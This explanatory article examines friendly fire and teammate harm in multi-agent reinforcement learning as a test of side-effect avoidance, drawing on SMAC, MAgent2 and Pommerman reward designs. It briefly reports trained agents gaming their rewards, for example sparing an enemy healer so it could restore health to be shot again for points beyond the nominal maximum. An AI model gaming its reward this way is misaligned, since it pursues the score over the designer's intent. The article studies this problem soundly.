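# Friendly fire and harm to teammates as a test of side-effect avoidance in multi-agent learning

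## Side effects, team rewards and harm to teammates

In multi-agent learning, friendly fire is damage that an agent's attack does to a member of its team. An agent is a program that chooses actions in an environment, usually a game or a simulation, and improves by trial and error. Agents that learn to fight, build or carry things as a team sometimes shoot, bomb, block or abandon one another. This is relevant to AI safety because one of the field's older worries is side effects, the damage an agent does on the way to its goal because its objective doesn't account for that damage. Side effects are hard to study in the open world because they take too many forms to list. Harm to a teammate is one visible form, and a simulator can count every hit. Whether that count measures anything beyond the game depends on why the harm happened.

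*Introduction and Historical Perspective*, a text for trainers from the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, quotes the official definition of fratricide, which covers unforeseen and unintended deaths and injuries that soldiers cause on their own side while using weapons to kill the enemy or destroy his equipment. The conditions that the harm be unforeseen and unintended don't carry over well to a learned policy. Nobody can ask the policy what it intended, and after a million practice games its estimates may account for the injury quite accurately. For learning agents, an attack counts as friendly fire if it damages the attacker's own side. Teammate harm is a wider category that covers any loss an agent causes a teammate, including by blocking its path, leaving it to the enemy or spoiling its work.

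### Learning alone and learning in a team

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many thousands of these steps, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to increase the total reward over time. The policy is the rule that links what the agent observes to what it does. Q-learning, one of the simplest learning algorithms, estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation. After each step, it moves the estimate slightly towards the sum of the reward received and the highest estimate for the next situation. The reward function is the only part of this process that reflects how the designer wants the agent to behave.

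Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents in a shared environment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a different kind of problem from single-agent learning because when one agent changes its policy, the results the others can expect from their own actions also change.

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, every agent receives the same reward, called the team reward. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, makes this the defining feature of the cooperative setting. At each step, every agent chooses an action based only on its own observations so far, the combined actions change the environment, and the team receives one joint reward.

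A team reward can depend only on who wins. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), a set of small battles for testing learning algorithms, has an option that gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A team reward can also track changes in health during the battle. The battle simulator *TABX* (2026) subtracts the enemies' average health from the allies' average health and rewards the change in that difference at every step. In a battle of five agents against five enemies, a teammate that drops from full health to zero lowers all five agents' rewards by 0.2, whatever caused the damage. If an enemy drops from full health to zero in the same step, the two changes cancel. TABX also adds +1 or −1 at the end of the battle, and its designers found that the −1 often made agents avoid combat. Partly for that reason, they count a battle that runs out of time with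 both sides equally healthy as a defeat.

### What counts as a side effect

Discussions of side effects usually start with a thought experiment from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot receives reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and no designer will think of everything. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimises it may do serious damage for a very small gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues expected disturbances to the wider environment to be bad on average, because its existing state may already reflect what people want.

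A negative side effect is harm that an agent causes while pursuing its task and that its reward function omits or underweights. For example, a self-driving car that yields to pedestrians and obeys every traffic rule may still drive fast through a puddle and soak people nearby.

*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which an agent moves along a line towards a goal. The agent can go fast and pollute heavily, go slowly and pollute moderately, or take a detour that leaves it worse off but removes some of the existing pollution. Its own reward depends only on arriving quickly. Q-learning on that reward led to an outcome that was inefficient once pollution was counted. When the experimenters kept the same algorithm but added a simple subsidy, the agent took the detour more often early in the episode, and less pollution built up.

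In economics, a negative externality is a harm, such as pollution, that falls on someone other than the party whose choice causes it. Amodei and colleagues thought that avoiding side effects was only a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, since there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. In their view, designers want an agent whose actions do not harm the interests of others, including humans. Later work took up this point. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) made an agent's reward depend partly on how well others could do after it had acted. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* defines negative side effects by how they affect other agents' agency, roughly their ability to act.

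On this reading, a teammate seems a better test object than a vase because it has tasks that another agent can obstruct, but a pure team reward removes much of this advantage. Agents that all receive the same reward have formally identical interests, so one cannot lose reward unless they all do. An agent that dies in a won battle scores as much as the survivors. Harm to a teammate is an externality only if the agents have individual rewards, as they do in some simulations, or if someone outside the team, in practice the designer, values the teammate for more than its contribution to the win.

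The vase also differs from a teammate in having no bearing on the task of moving the box. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), a survey of the field, sorts side effects by seven properties, including severity, reversibility and whether the effect stops the agent from completing its task. Much of the research it reviews deals with effects that don't stop the agent from completing its task. Losing a teammate usually makes the task harder, so even a reward with no term for teammates gives them some protection, in proportion to their usefulness. An agent that spares a useful teammate may still show no restraint towards a bystander who is no use to it.

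### Four causes of teammate harm

A count of hits lumps together harms with quite different origins. At least four are worth keeping apart.

In cases of **omission**, the reward doesn't account for harm to teammates. For example, if each agent earns reward only for the enemies it destroys itself, an agent that pushes a teammate into the line of fire on its way to the next target loses no reward directly. This is the same problem as in the vase example, where the reward omits the damage to the vase.

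**Misplaced blame.** Even when the reward includes a penalty for harm, training can penalize the wrong agent. In the five-a-side battle above, all five agents receive the same −0.2 when one of them falls, including four that may have had nothing to do with it. *QLLM* (2025) describes credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each agent's actions contributed to a shared result, as a central challenge of cooperative learning. *Look Back* (2026) isolates this problem in a one-step task where each agent does best by matching its action to its own private context, but the reward depends on every agent's action. Adding agents makes it harder for each one to learn the effect of its own action, because the others may have caused a good or bad reward. As a result, an agent can keep shooting carelessly for a long time, and a teammate that did no harm can learn to hang back.

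An agent can harm a teammate out of ignorance, because it cannot see the teammate or has not yet learned what its own actions do. Agents in the StarCraft benchmark observe nothing beyond a fixed radius, so, as Samvelyan and colleagues note, they cannot tell a distant teammate from a dead one. An agent can therefore abandon a teammate without knowing that it is alive. Early in training, an agent also has to try actions to learn what they do, and some of those actions will hit teammates. Amodei and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, safe exploration, and give the example of a cleaning robot that experiments with mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

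In a **sacrifice**, the reward counts whatever the teammate contributes to winning, the agent's estimates are accurate, and the action that endangers the teammate is still the best one available. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) found something close to this in simulated fighter aircraft, in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A stronger penalty for friendly fire reduced it, but the aircraft flew more cautiously and more fights ended in draws. They concluded that accepting the risk of friendly fire can improve combat performance.

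Only omission produces a side effect in the strict sense. Amodei and colleagues class side effects as failures of the objective, which lead to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Perfect learning would end misplaced blame, since the agents would work out who had done what, and it would also end the accidents of early exploration. An agent that cannot see its teammate would go on hurting it, but better sensors would help without any change to the reward. Sacrifice is harder to classify because perfect learning only makes it more reliable. It differs from omission in whether the reward leaves out something the designer values, and nobody can establish that by watching a replay.

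Saisubramanian and colleagues define negative side effects more broadly, as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. They attribute these effects to incomplete knowledge in general, including a poor reward function. In their example, self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The objective of not running into obstacles was sensible, but the cars lacked the knowledge that edging forward would startle the birds into moving. Under this definition, harm caused by an agent's ignorance is also a side effect. The narrower definition, which covers only harm caused by a poor reward function, is more useful for judging friendly fire as a test because the two causes need different remedies, and a better reward does not help an agent that cannot see whom it is about to hit.

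### One shot, worked through

A single decision, with arbitrary figures, shows how sacrifice comes about and how hard it is to distinguish from omission. An agent can fire at an enemy or hold fire. If it fires, it hits the enemy with probability 0.8 and, independently, its teammate with probability 0.3. The team's chance of winning then depends on who is left.

| Result of firing | Probability | Chance of winning | Product |
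|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy hit, teammate alive | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.532 |
| Both hit | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.168 |
| Neither hit | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.070 |
| Only the teammate hit | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.012 |
| All results | 1.00 | | 0.782 |

Firing wins 78.2% of the time, while holding fire harms no one and wins 50% of the time. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the expected reward is 0.564 for firing and 0 for holding, so the best policy is to fire every time, which hits the teammate in 30% of cases. More training will not lower that figure. Better sensors will not lower it either, because the agent's odds are already correct, and neither will dividing blame more fairly, because only one agent is acting.

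The win-only reward gives the agent a small incentive to avoid hitting its teammate. The team wins 86% of the games in which the shot misses the teammate and 60% of those in which it hits, so a hit lowers the team's chance of winning by 26 percentage points. If the agent had a second weapon that was just as likely to hit the enemy but less likely to hit the teammate, it would win more often by using it.

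Without such a weapon, the protection is weak. If *q* is the probability that the shot hits the teammate, the chance of winning after firing is 0.86 − 0.26*q*. This is 0.782 when *q* is 0.3 and 0.60 when *q* is 1, both above the 0.50 for holding fire. A win-only reward therefore favours firing even when the shot is certain to hit the teammate. The learning signal also favours firing, since games in which the agent shoots its teammate bring an average reward of +0.2 and holding fire brings 0.

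Whether the 30% rate of hits on the teammate is a side effect depends on whether the teammate's injury matters apart from winning. If the designer wants only wins, the hits are an acceptable consequence of playing well, and the reward function is correct. If the teammate represents someone whose injury matters whatever the result, the reward function underweights that injury, and the hits are a side effect in the strict sense. A researcher could track the hits with a hidden score, a measure used for evaluation that the agent never receives as reward, but the score would be 0.30 in both cases. The researcher can use it to measure side effects only after deciding how much the teammate matters apart from the win.

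### Remedies, and a question left open in 2020

Researchers have tried three remedies for harm to teammates. The first is credit assignment, which estimates how much each agent contributed to a shared loss. One example is the difference reward, which is the team's score minus the score it would have had if the agent had been absent or had taken a default action. The second is an impact penalty, which reduces an agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the environment or the prospects of others. The third is reward sharing, which gives each agent a fraction of its teammates' individual rewards, so an agent that causes a teammate's loss also loses reward.

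The research on side effects that Saisubramanian and colleagues surveyed in 2020 had studied how a single agent affects its environment, and they listed multi-agent settings among the open questions. They thought one agent might be able to reverse damage done by another. But they also noted that feedback may show only that a joint action caused harm, so a remedy needs some way to identify the agent responsible.

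*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024), which shares two of the survey's three authors, studies robots that push boxes in separate areas, where certain floors make a loud noise if neighbouring robots push at the same moment. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) considers warehouse robots that block people from a narrow corridor when several of them carry large shelves through it together. In both studies, each robot does little or no harm when it works alone. The survey called for finding the one responsible agent, but in such cases no single agent is clearly responsible. The people affected by the noise or the blocked corridor are also not members of the team.

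## StarCraft and MAgent: benchmarks in which teammates cannot be hit

Blame is easiest to assign when one agent directly harms a teammate, but two widely used team-combat benchmarks make this impossible. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), the set of small battles introduced above, agents have no action for attacking a teammate. In MAgent2, a collection of grid worlds for large numbers of agents, they can attack a teammate, but the attack has no effect. A friendly-fire count of zero in either benchmark is therefore a result of the rules, not evidence of what the agents learned.

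### What an agent can attack

SMAC runs on StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. Each agent controls one unit and picks from a short list of actions at every step. According to Samvelyan and colleagues, a living unit can move in one of four directions, stop, or attack a specific enemy within range. Medivacs, which are flying healers, can heal teammates but cannot attack.

A unit could still hit a teammate by accident if its weapon damaged everything in an area. Two units in SMAC have area weapons. The colossus fires a sweeping beam, and the baneling rolls into its target and explodes. Neither seems to hurt its own side. GosuGamers' *Banelings doesn't hurt friendly units*, a news item from 2010, quotes a confirmation that the explosion spares both a player's own units and those of allies. The evidence on the colossus is weaker. In *Which units deal friendly fire?*, a thread on the game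 publisher's forum, a player's list leaves out the colossus and includes only the high templar, the disruptor, the siege tank and the widow mine, none of which appears in SMAC.

StarCraft II does have friendly fire, but SMAC's battles leave out the units that cause it. According to a player in another thread, *Terran Bio and Siege Tank Friendly Fire Question*, a siege tank's shell does 40 points of damage, plus 30 against armoured units, to everything within about 0.47 squares of the impact. Units out to 0.78 squares take half the damage and units out to 1.25 squares take a quarter, whichever side they are on. A marine, the basic infantry unit, has 45 health points, so a direct hit from its own side's tank would leave it with 5. A SMAC battle with siege tanks and marines on the same team would test friendly fire directly.

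At least two of SMAC's successors kept the restriction. Ellis, Moalla and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, randomised the units and their starting positions but left the interface unchanged. They mention splash damage to allies from banelings, probably enemy ones, since they elsewhere describe the explosion as damaging enemy units. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *StarCraft+*, set two learning teams against each other, but an agent can still attack only hostile units. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, rebuilt SMAC without the commercial game. Their baneling damages a circle around itself, and they mention no exemption for teammates when describing the attack, so friendly fire may be possible there.

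Farama Foundation's *Battle*, the MAgent2 documentation for a fight between two teams of 81 agents, states that an attack on a teammate "will not be registered". Farama Foundation's *Battlefield* has the same rule for teams of 12 in a larger space with obstacles. An agent can either move or attack each turn, so one that attacks a teammate does no damage and wastes its turn.

### What the reward counts

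By default, SMAC rewards the team as a whole. According to Michalski and colleagues, the team earns one point for each point of health or shield it removes from an enemy, 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. The code then rescales the total so that a perfect battle is worth about 20.

In a battle of eight marines against eight, a team can earn 360 points for removing all the enemies' health, 80 for killing them and 200 for winning. The total of 640 is rescaled to 20. A winning team gets 20 whether it loses no health or has only one marine left. If all eight marines die after killing seven enemies and leaving the last one unhurt, the team gets about 12, while a team that stays out of the fight gets 0.

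SMAC's code can also penalize allied losses, through two settings that Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) explain in *UneVEn*. By default, `reward_only_positive` is on and the code ignores harm to the agents' own team. When it is off, the code subtracts from the reward the health the team has lost and a penalty for each death, both multiplied by `reward_negative_scale`, which defaults to 0.5. Suppose the one survivor of the marine battle is unhurt. The seven dead marines account for 315 health points and 70 points for deaths. At a scale of 0.5, the narrow win earns 447.5 points before rescaling, against 640 for the flawless one. At a scale of 1, which weights both sides' losses equally, it earns 255.

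According to Gupta and colleagues, SMAC's designers deliberately dropped the penalty with the learning algorithm QMIX in mind. Shimon Whiteson worked on both SMAC and *UneVEn*, so this account is more credible than an outsider's guess.

The default is still in use. The reward formula in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has terms only for damage to enemies, kills and victory. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) compares three rewards for SMAX, another SMAC-style benchmark, and none of them penalizes allied losses.

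Other researchers have changed the reward. DI-engine, a software library for reinforcement learning, subtracts the team's lost health at each step. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a version of SMAC with infrequent rewards, in which an ally's death is one of the few events that produce feedback. Li and colleagues penalise "self-inflicted harm and death", which presumably means losses the team suffers, since its agents cannot attack one another. Two papers that report results on SMAC may therefore differ in whether the training reward took teammates' deaths into account.

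| Benchmark | Can an attack hit a teammate? | Does the default reward fall when a teammate is hurt or dies? | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC | No | No, but there is an optional setting | Win rate |
| SMACv2 | No | No | Win rate |
| SMAClite | Not by aiming; unclear for explosions | No | Total reward |
| StarCraft+ | No | Yes | Win rate |
| MAgent2 Battle and Battlefield | No | Only for the agent that dies | Each agent's own reward |

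Unlike the other benchmarks, MAgent2 gives each agent its own reward. An agent gets 5 for killing an opponent and loses 0.1 when it dies, though death also ends its chance to earn more. A teammate's death does not directly change its reward. Harm to a teammate would therefore be a true externality, but the rules prevent the most direct form, which is hitting one.

### What happens when losses count

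Adding allied losses to the reward is an obvious repair, but a large penalty can make SMAC much harder to learn. When Gupta and colleagues added these losses at a scale of 1, the battle between two teams of eight marines, which the benchmark classes as easy, became very hard for QMIX and the related algorithm VDN. Three other algorithms also failed on many maps. At a scale of 0.5, QMIX and VDN still performed adequately.

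Gupta and colleagues explain the failure with a smaller game. Two agents stand next to a prey animal, and each can move left, move right or try to catch it. If both try, the team earns *r*. If only one tries, the team loses *p*. Early in training both agents act at random, so each tries to catch the prey a third of the time. From one agent's point of view, the average results are:

- trying to catch: *r*/3 − 2*p*/3
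- moving: −*p*/3, because the partner sometimes tries alone

Moving looks better whenever *p* is larger than *r*, even though catching the prey together is the best outcome. The agents then move more often, which makes one agent's attempt to catch the prey even more likely to fail. This trap is called relative overgeneralisation. More generally, if the partner tries with probability *c*, catching looks worse than moving when *r* is less than *p*(1/*c* − 2). At *c* = 3/7, catching looks worse only if the penalty is more than three times the reward, and when *c* is above one half, no penalty is large enough.

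Attacking in a battle is like trying to catch the prey. It is worthwhile when teammates attack too, but an agent that attacks alone gets hurt. If the reward includes a large penalty for injuries, agents whose teammates are still acting at random can learn to stay away from the enemy. The penalty for losing in TABX had a similar effect.

QMIX and VDN are prone to the trap because they estimate a value for each agent's action and combine the estimates in a way that can't fully represent cases where the best action depends on what a teammate does. Gupta and colleagues' method, *UneVEn*, has agents explore with policies for similar tasks, some of them easier, with different rewards. It reliably outperformed the other algorithms on every SMAC map they tested with the full penalty, so the failures don't show that a team has to choose between winning and protecting its members. In 2025 Li and colleagues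 trained QMIX and VDN with a penalty for losses, and both generally improved during training. But their opponents were also learning and draws were penalized, so the results aren't directly comparable.

### The harm that remains possible

Without friendly fire, agents can still use a teammate as a decoy, block its way or leave it to the enemy. Michalski and colleagues described the tactics they saw trained agents use in SMAClite, noting that the descriptions were their own interpretation. In one battle, two units called stalkers face a powerful stationary enemy. One stalker draws the enemy's fire until the stalker is nearly dead, then backs off so that the enemy turns on the other. Both keep attacking until they die, and the team sometimes wins.

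In another battle, three stalkers have to lead five stronger opponents around the map, shooting as they retreat. The weakest stalker attacked from behind the other two. Once few opponents remained, the stalkers fought less carefully, standing still instead of retreating. Michalski and colleagues thought this was probably because "there is no penalty for dying".

In a stranger case, the agents left an enemy medivac alive until last and even stopped shooting at damaged enemies so that it could heal them, because they earned more reward for shooting off the restored health. They averaged a reward of 24.63 in a battle where the nominal maximum was 20. Dragging out a fight this way exposes the agents' own team to more fire, and the reward doesn't count the team's injuries.

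Units can block one another because they take up space. Michalski and colleagues programmed stationary units never to move aside, since surrounding an enemy or blocking its path is a legitimate tactic in StarCraft. Six agents used this rule to form a line against 24 attackers in a narrow corridor. The rule also lets a stationary agent trap a retreating teammate, and the reward treats the two uses differently only through their effect on the battle.

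Abandonment is easiest to see in SMACv2. In battles with many banelings, Ellis and colleagues found that agents learned to spread out and hide in corners, where they could win by default if the enemy banelings blew themselves up. Spreading out protects the team because each explosion hits fewer units, but an agent in a corner does nothing to help a teammate the banelings have found. In the original SMAC, agents see no further than nine units of distance, so one that has fled can't tell whether its teammates are still alive.

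Samvelyan and colleagues recommend pausing training at intervals to run 32 test battles and reporting the share won. This win rate doesn't reflect how many units survive, so a victory with eight survivors counts the same as a victory with one. By 2022, as Ellis and colleagues note, algorithms were winning almost every battle on most SMAC maps, so win rate could barely reflect any further improvement in how they won.

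Ellis and colleagues also trained agents that could see only the number of the current step and their own identity. With MAPPO, a standard algorithm, these blind agents did as well as agents with normal observations on several maps, including the one with 20 zerglings (small, fast attackers) and 4 banelings on each side. The blind agents couldn't perceive their teammates' injuries or respond to them, so a high win rate on those maps is little evidence of teamwork. In SMACv2, blind agents could not learn a good policy on any map. Agents there have to pay attention to the battle, but the win rate still doesn't measure how many teammates died.

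Researchers could easily count survivors and report the count as a hidden score, because SMAC's code already tracks allied health for its optional penalty. The count would separate wins with many allied deaths from wins with few, but it would not show whether a dead teammate was used as bait or was unlucky, because the enemy does the damage in both cases.

### Why designers leave friendly fire out

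Allowing attacks on teammates would make learning harder. In SMAC's battle of 27 marines against 30, a living agent has at most 35 actions: 30 attacks, four moves and stopping. Attacks on its 26 teammates would bring the total to 61. If everyone were in range, an agent choosing at random would aim at a teammate about 43% of the time. Agents would spend much of early training shooting each other, and most of what they learned at first would be never to do so. Researchers who want to compare coordination algorithms would use a lot of computation teaching agents this obvious lesson.

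Accidental hits from area weapons are harder to dismiss on those grounds, because avoiding them takes judgement about where teammates are and where they are going. In *Biased Area Damage Abilities / Attacks*, a forum thread about StarCraft II, a player argues that some area weapons spare their own side because the units that use them fight at close quarters, or alongside units that do, and could not avoid hitting friends. This is one player's interpretation, but it fits the baneling, which has to reach the enemy before it explodes. A benchmark built from such units leaves out situations where an agent must weigh a good shot against the risk of hitting a teammate.

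These choices distort any survey of the evidence. Ellis and colleagues describe SMAC as perhaps the most popular benchmark of its kind, and many prominent papers rely on it. A search of those papers for friendly fire would find almost none because their agents could not shoot teammates, so the results don't show whether cooperative agents rarely hurt one another. That evidence has to come from the fewer environments that allow such harm, such as Pommerman, where a bomb can kill the teammate of the agent that placed it. This sample is also biased, since researchers may be more likely to build and write about such environments when friendly fire causes trouble. Neither group of environments can show how often learning agents in general would harm their teammates.

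## Pommerman: bombs that kill teammates under a win-or-lose reward

Pommerman is a research version of Bomberman, a console game in which players blow up walls and one another on a small grid. *Pommerman* (Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a benchmark for multi-agent learning, and NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, hosted a team contest in it that December. A bomb kills every agent in its reach, including the one that placed it and that agent's teammate. The game therefore allows the direct harm that SMAC and MAgent2 rule out, while its reward depends only on which team wins.

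### The rules

The board is an 11 × 11 grid. Some cells are blocked by rigid walls, which are permanent, and others by wooden walls, which bombs can destroy. Four agents start in the corners, with teammates diagonally opposite each other. At every step, each agent stays still, places a bomb, or moves one cell up, down, left or right.

A bomb explodes after ten steps and sends flames along its row and column. The flames initially reach one cell in each direction (Perez-Liebana, Gaina and colleagues, 2019, *Analysis of Statistical Forward Planning Methods in Pommerman*). Half the wooden walls hide items that give an agent an extra bomb, a longer blast or the ability to kick bombs. Flames set off any bomb they touch, so a bomb with seven steps left can explode immediately. A kicked bomb slides one cell per step until something stops it, so a bomb that was harmless where it lay can explode beside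 a teammate.

Agents see only the part of the board around them. Resnick and colleagues give the visible area as 5 × 5 cells, *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman* (Peng, Pang and colleagues, 2018) gives 7 × 7, and *Skynet* (Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) gives a radius of four cells, or 9 × 9. Blasts can reach beyond any of these areas. RBC Borealis, the Canadian laboratory that entered Skynet in the contest, notes that an agent can die without ever seeing the bomb.

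A team loses when both its members are dead. If both teams still have survivors after 800 steps, the game is a tie. The only reward comes at the end, when both teammates get +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. An agent that dies at step 50 still gets +1 if its teammate goes on to win.

### Why a fatal bomb teaches so little

Teammates start far apart, so an agent's early bombs mostly endanger the agent itself. The danger to its teammate grows when the two fight side by side, which is often good tactics. In *Pow-Wow*, Yoneda, Walter and Naradowsky (2020) recorded people playing in pairs and found that partners typically converged on the first enemy they saw.

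A hypothetical game shows what an agent can learn from the result. At step 100, the agent places a bomb near an enemy. Over the next nine steps it backs away, while its teammate comes to help and walks into the bomb's row. At step 110 the explosion kills both the enemy and the teammate, and neither teammate receives a reward. At step 300 the surviving agent kills the last enemy, and both teammates receive +1.

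The most obvious difficulty is the delay between the bomb and the final reward. Learning algorithms usually multiply a reward by a discount factor for every step between the action and the reward. *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Kartal and colleagues, 2019) used a factor of 0.9, which would give the final +1 a weight of less than one billionth in crediting the bomb. *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) used 0.999 in a smaller version of the game. That raises the weight to 0.82, but every later action gets at least as much credit as the bomb. An algorithm that also learns to estimate the chance of winning can do better, because its estimate should drop when the teammate dies, only ten steps after the bomb. However, it needs many finished games to make that estimate reliable.

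Even an agent that notices the death may not know who caused it. Resnick and colleagues' list of what an agent observes includes each visible bomb's blast strength and remaining life, but not its owner. Gao and colleagues thought that working out the owner was intractable in general, given how much of the board is hidden. An agent's supply of bombs goes back up when its own bomb explodes, so if its teammate dies on the same step, the agent may be to blame. But another bomb may have exploded at the same moment, an enemy may have kicked the agent's bomb, or someone else's bomb may have set it off. The simulator must already keep track of owners to return bombs to the right agents, and Gao and colleagues suggested changing the environment to reveal during training who had placed and kicked each bomb.

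The reward in the invented game also seems to have the wrong sign. It reinforces both placing the bomb that killed the teammate and the teammate's walk into the flames. Gao and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent kills one opponent and then itself before its teammate wins the game, and the shared reward encourages the self-kill. Over enough games this should correct itself, because a lone survivor presumably wins less often than a pair. But if trading a teammate for an enemy does win games, the bomb is a useful sacrifice under the rules, and the reward is correct to reinforce it.

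Opponents who blow themselves up add more noise. RBC Borealis trained agents against SimpleAgent, the scripted player that comes with the game, and the agents learned to win without placing bombs. When two agents try to enter the same cell, the game cancels both moves. The trained agent waited for SimpleAgent to place a bomb, then kept trying to enter the cell SimpleAgent needed to escape through until the bomb went off.

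Bombs are so dangerous to the agents that place them that many agents never get far enough to endanger a teammate. In their exploration paper, Gao and colleagues calculated how often an agent that places a bomb and then moves at random dies in its own blast. The probability is 38% to 46% on a typical starting board, depending on the agent's corner, and 16% on an empty board. In a long corridor with one way out, only one of the nearly two million (5⁹) possible sequences of moves is safe. At a risk of 40% per bomb, an agent that has to place eight bombs to reach its enemies has a 98% chance of dying first.

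Agents often learn to stop placing bombs, which Resnick and colleagues describe as a local optimum. Such an agent never kills its teammate, but only because it places no bombs. A count of teammate kills in Pommerman therefore means little without the number of bombs placed.

### Skynet's penalty follows the death

The Skynet entry placed second among the learning agents at NeurIPS and fifth of 25 overall. One neural network controlled both teammates, each from its own view of the board. Its designers added smaller rewards to the one given at the end of the game. An agent earned 0.5 when an enemy died and lost 0.5 when its teammate died. If the team won, a member that had died got 0.5, and a draw earned nothing. Collecting items or moving to new cells earned between 0.001 and 0.02.

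The −0.5 shortens the delay from hundreds of steps to ten, but an agent receives it whether the teammate is killed by the agent's bomb, an enemy's bomb or the teammate's own. The +0.5 works the same way, so an agent is rewarded for an enemy's mistakes. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their rewards were still noisy because they did not clearly separate one agent's contribution from another's. In the exploration paper, the same four researchers describe the −0.5 as the reward for "killing a teammate". The Skynet wording, "on a teammate's death", is probably the accurate one, since the game doesn't reveal who owned the bomb.

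Penalizing an agent for a teammate's death, whatever the cause, can still teach it caution, but slowly. Suppose a teammate has a 30% chance of dying in the next few steps, and placing a bomb raises this to 40%. On average the bomb lowers the agent's reward by 0.05, as it should. But the agent is also penalized for deaths it didn't cause, so it would need to try both placing and not placing the bomb about 180 times each before the difference reached two standard errors. If it were penalized only for deaths its bomb caused, it would need about 36 tries of each.

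The amount of misplaced blame Skynet received depends on its opponents. It trained first against a team that never moved, then against one that chose randomly among safe moves, and neither placed bombs. The training version of the game also had no collapsing walls, which can kill agents. Almost every teammate that died in training must therefore have been killed by its own bomb or its partner's. The rare exceptions would be deaths from bombs that an opponent had kicked. Skynet faced enemy bombs only later, in the contest. A count of teammates lost in training would have measured almost entirely the harm the team did to itself, but Gao and colleagues did not report one.

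RBC Borealis based the 0.5 for dead winners on difference rewards, but Skynet's version gives less to whichever teammate dies first and never estimates how the team would have done without that agent. An agent that blows up its partner and then wins gets the full reward, while the partner gets half. RBC Borealis found that the change improved play. But it says that under this rule a team can never learn to have one agent sacrifice itself for the win, and that an agent that kills one enemy and dies fighting the other gets too little credit.

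Skynet won about 70% of its training games against the motionless team and never reached 20% against the random movers. Almost all the other games were draws, because opponents that place no bombs rarely kill anyone. In separate tests, it won 70% of games against SimpleAgent but only about 10% against CautiousAgent, a modified SimpleAgent that places a bomb only when the bomb is certain to kill an opponent. These percentages don't measure how many teammates died.

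### Navocado and later training methods

Peng and colleagues describe no penalty for a teammate's death and no ban on bombing near a teammate in their account of Navocado, the best learning agent in the same contest. Instead, they introduced the game's difficulties gradually, over four stages. In the first, a single learning agent played beside a scripted SimpleAgent, with the default reward, and learned to hide from explosions and collect items. The second stage added a reward for items, which taught the agent to blast wooden walls. A second learning agent did not replace the scripted teammate until the third stage, and the agents could not kick bombs until the fourth.

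Peng and colleagues also started with a discount factor of 0.5 and raised it gradually. At 0.5, the result of a bomb ten steps later has a weight of about 0.001, so early in training an agent has almost no incentive to learn what its bombs do. It can still learn to dodge flames that are about to reach it. Peng and colleagues found that low discount factors favoured reactive skills like this, while higher ones favoured planning. Matches grew longer in the third stage, as the agents became better at escaping. Once they could kick, they attacked more, and the average game shortened from about 500 steps to 400. The agents still had trouble working with a teammate they couldn't see.

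Navocado won the learning category without Skynet's rules about teammates. The two entries differed in almost everything else, so this result doesn't show that the rules were useless.

In *TLeague*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained agents against current and earlier versions of themselves, and these agents beat Navocado. During training, a single network estimated the team's prospects from both teammates' information, which helps with limited sight, but each agent still acted on its own view. They reported wins, losses and ties.

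Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, combined staged training with self-play. Their agents faced opponents that stood still, then opponents that moved, then opponents that also placed bombs. The agents advanced to the next stage whenever they won 55% of games. Early on, they earned 0.1 for each item and 0.005 for each bomb. These rewards were multiplied by 1 − tanh(1.2*x*), where *x* is the average number of enemies killed per game, so they faded as the agents killed more enemies. The multiplier is 1 when *x* is 0, about 0.17 when *x* is 1, and nearly 0 when *x* is 2. After the three stages, five learning agents and the three scripted opponents played each other for 200 million steps, with stronger opponents more likely to be chosen.

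The resulting agent won 96% of its games against Skynet and 88% against both Navocado and Neoteric, a rule-based entry from the 2019 contest. It did far worse against six entries that search ahead through possible moves or let teammates communicate, winning 30% of games against one and less than 10% against each of the others.

In this system, a beginner agent is rewarded for placing bombs and not penalized for dying, which counters the tendency to avoid bombs. The final reward is +1 for each dead enemy, −1 for dying and −1 for a tie, with no term for a teammate's death. If only the agent that died receives the −1 for dying, as the list suggests, an agent that blows up its partner gets no penalty for that death, while the partner does. The harm then results from an omission in the reward and is an externality in the economic sense, which was not the case under Pommerman's original shared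 reward.

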